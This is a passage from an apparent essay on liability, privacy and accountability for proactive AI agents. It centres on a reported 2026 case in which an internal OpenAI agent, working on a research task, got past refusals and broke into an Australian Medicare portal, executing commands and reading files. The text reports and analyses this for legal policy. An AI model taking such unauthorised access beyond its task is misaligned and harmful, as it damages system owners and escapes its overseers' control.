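Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, covers systems that act unasked only if they are high-risk. A shopping assistant normally isn't, but an autonomic manager might be, because the high-risk list includes safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure. Software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre could qualify, while software that only moves memory between databases probably would not. Article 14 does not entitle anyone to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew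 it in 2025.

Injured people claim compensation mainly under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that is likely. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which helps because injured people often can't explain what caused their loss.

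The directive suits proactive systems quite well in how it treats unexpected behaviour. A court assessing a defect must take account of the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if nobody told the machine to do it.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Suppose the assistant turns off the heating in January because the house is empty, and the pipes burst. If the software was defective, the owner can claim for the damaged floor. She can also claim if the assistant deletes her family photographs. She can't claim for the tent, because the directive excludes purely economic loss, which means losing money without injury or damage to property. It also excludes invasions of privacy when they are the only harm.

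### Watching in order to anticipate

The assistant could connect the camping trip with the missing tent only because it was reading its owner's email. An assistant that waits for requests only needs to read what each request requires, such as one email when she asks it to put Thursday's meeting in her calendar. An assistant that finds such meetings by itself has to read all her email, because it can't know beforehand which messages matter. If she receives 100 emails a day and the assistant books four meetings a week, it reads 175 emails for every booking.

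Proactive assistance is difficult to reconcile with two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use them later in incompatible ways. Data minimisation allows it to process only the data that those purposes require. Unlike "booking meetings", "noticing anything a user might need" is not a specific purpose, and almost any fact about the user could turn out to be relevant to it.

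Tennenhouse's plan for shared sensors had the same difficulty from the start. Under it, a microphone installed to detect intruders could also be used to measure how many people attend meetings or how loudly they argue. A privacy lawyer would often see the single-purpose sensor he wanted to replace as a safeguard.

Consent solves only part of this problem. It must be as easy to withdraw as to give, and it must be specific and informed. But when the tent's owner connects her inbox, neither she nor the company can list what the assistant will infer over the next year. The assistant also reads messages from her brother and her friends, who have not consented. The GDPR exempts her purely personal use of those messages, but it still applies to the company that processes them for her.

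A company can reply that it doesn't need consent, because a customer who orders an anticipatory service has made a contract that requires observation. This argument is reasonable for her own data if the company describes the service clearly and uses the data for nothing else. It is weaker for her brother's data, because he has no contract.

An assistant that collects less data may make more unwanted suggestions. HALO's annotators accepted more reminders from models that had looked up relevant records, and better information may be part of the reason. An assistant could still limit when or where it has access, by processing email on the owner's own device or by reading it once and keeping only the dates of trips.

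Privacy also conflicts with accountability. To explain the tent purchase, the company needs a record that the assistant read the camping email, searched for evidence of a tent and found none. Keeping such a full record for every action would create a detailed diary of the owner's life. The company could instead keep a reference to the email and delete the record when the tent's return period ends, but then nobody could investigate an error discovered a year later.

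### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a request, so it was not proactive in quite the same way as the shopping assistant, but the request did not include the break-in.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened fairly exactly from emails and text messages tabled in parliament that November. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without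 an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

The government and OpenAI both described the harm as limited. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. In September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent's dealings with three other sites, including the Institute's, appeared to be "entirely normal". The later timeline shows that this was too generous in at least one case, because the agent had also tried to get non-public data from the Institute.

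The dates below are in Australian Eastern time, which is why the break-in falls on 19 June here and on 18 June in most reports.

| Date | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 AM | The agent entered the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 AM | OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | OpenAI |
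| 11 September, 2:12 PM | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email in a daily check | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the vulnerability | Security staff and technology executives at the agency |
| 19 September | Word reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Senior government |
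| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine within the government. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Australia was also partly responsible for the first delay. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says the investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

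OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* identifies it as the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Kwon apologised and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately even if it had only partial information, monitor training more closely, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. He accepted that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak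 için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on the Guardian's coverage.

The hearing put OpenAI's account on the public record, but that was the company's own account, not an independent finding. The government had commissioned a review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the full report. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

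Here too, the answer differs across the four senses of responsibility. The agent's actions and a weakness in an old government system together caused the breach. Nobody appears to have authorised the break-in, although OpenAI had authorised the research, the internet access and the absence of safeguards. OpenAI held the records that could explain the breach, so the agency depended on the company for evidence of what had happened to its own server. Nobody has yet been held liable.

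Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press report, says that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The report also says that the agent broke no current law. The police reply doesn't establish that, since an unreported incident can still be an offence.

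But a prosecution would have faced a serious obstacle. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. The staff who started the agent apparently intended it to do research. The agent worked around refusals, which would be good evidence of knowledge in a human employee. But the Code attributes to a company the conduct of its employees, agents and officers, and a program is probably none of these in the legal sense. This is a practical version of Hildebrandt's problem, because the court could not blame the only participant that behaved as if it knew the access was unauthorised.

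The European laws would not have fitted much better. The Product Liability Directive provides compensation for individuals, not government agencies, and it covers products that have reached the market or gone into service. This model was internal and still under evaluation.

The review therefore suggested an offence that doesn't depend on attributing knowledge to the machine or its makers. A company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the aim was that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials.

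Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. A developer that let an internal agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet might fall short, but it could reply that it has to test such agents somewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post based on the official documents and press reports, notes that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

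Bot Mutiny also quotes recommendations to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting and to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Protection from prosecution would give companies less reason to hide incidents, but also less reason to prevent harm. A possible compromise is to bar the use of a company's disclosures as evidence against it, but still allow prosecution based on evidence from other sources. That would help only if such evidence existed, and in the Medicare case the agency had noticed nothing until OpenAI's email.

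The suggested offence is also aimed at the developer of the model. If a hospital or a bank connected a well-tested agent to its systems, removed the limits and let it act freely on other people's websites, the hospital or bank would have made the reckless decision, not the developer. Parliament would need to create a separate duty for businesses that deploy agents, and the government does not plan to introduce its legislation until 2027.
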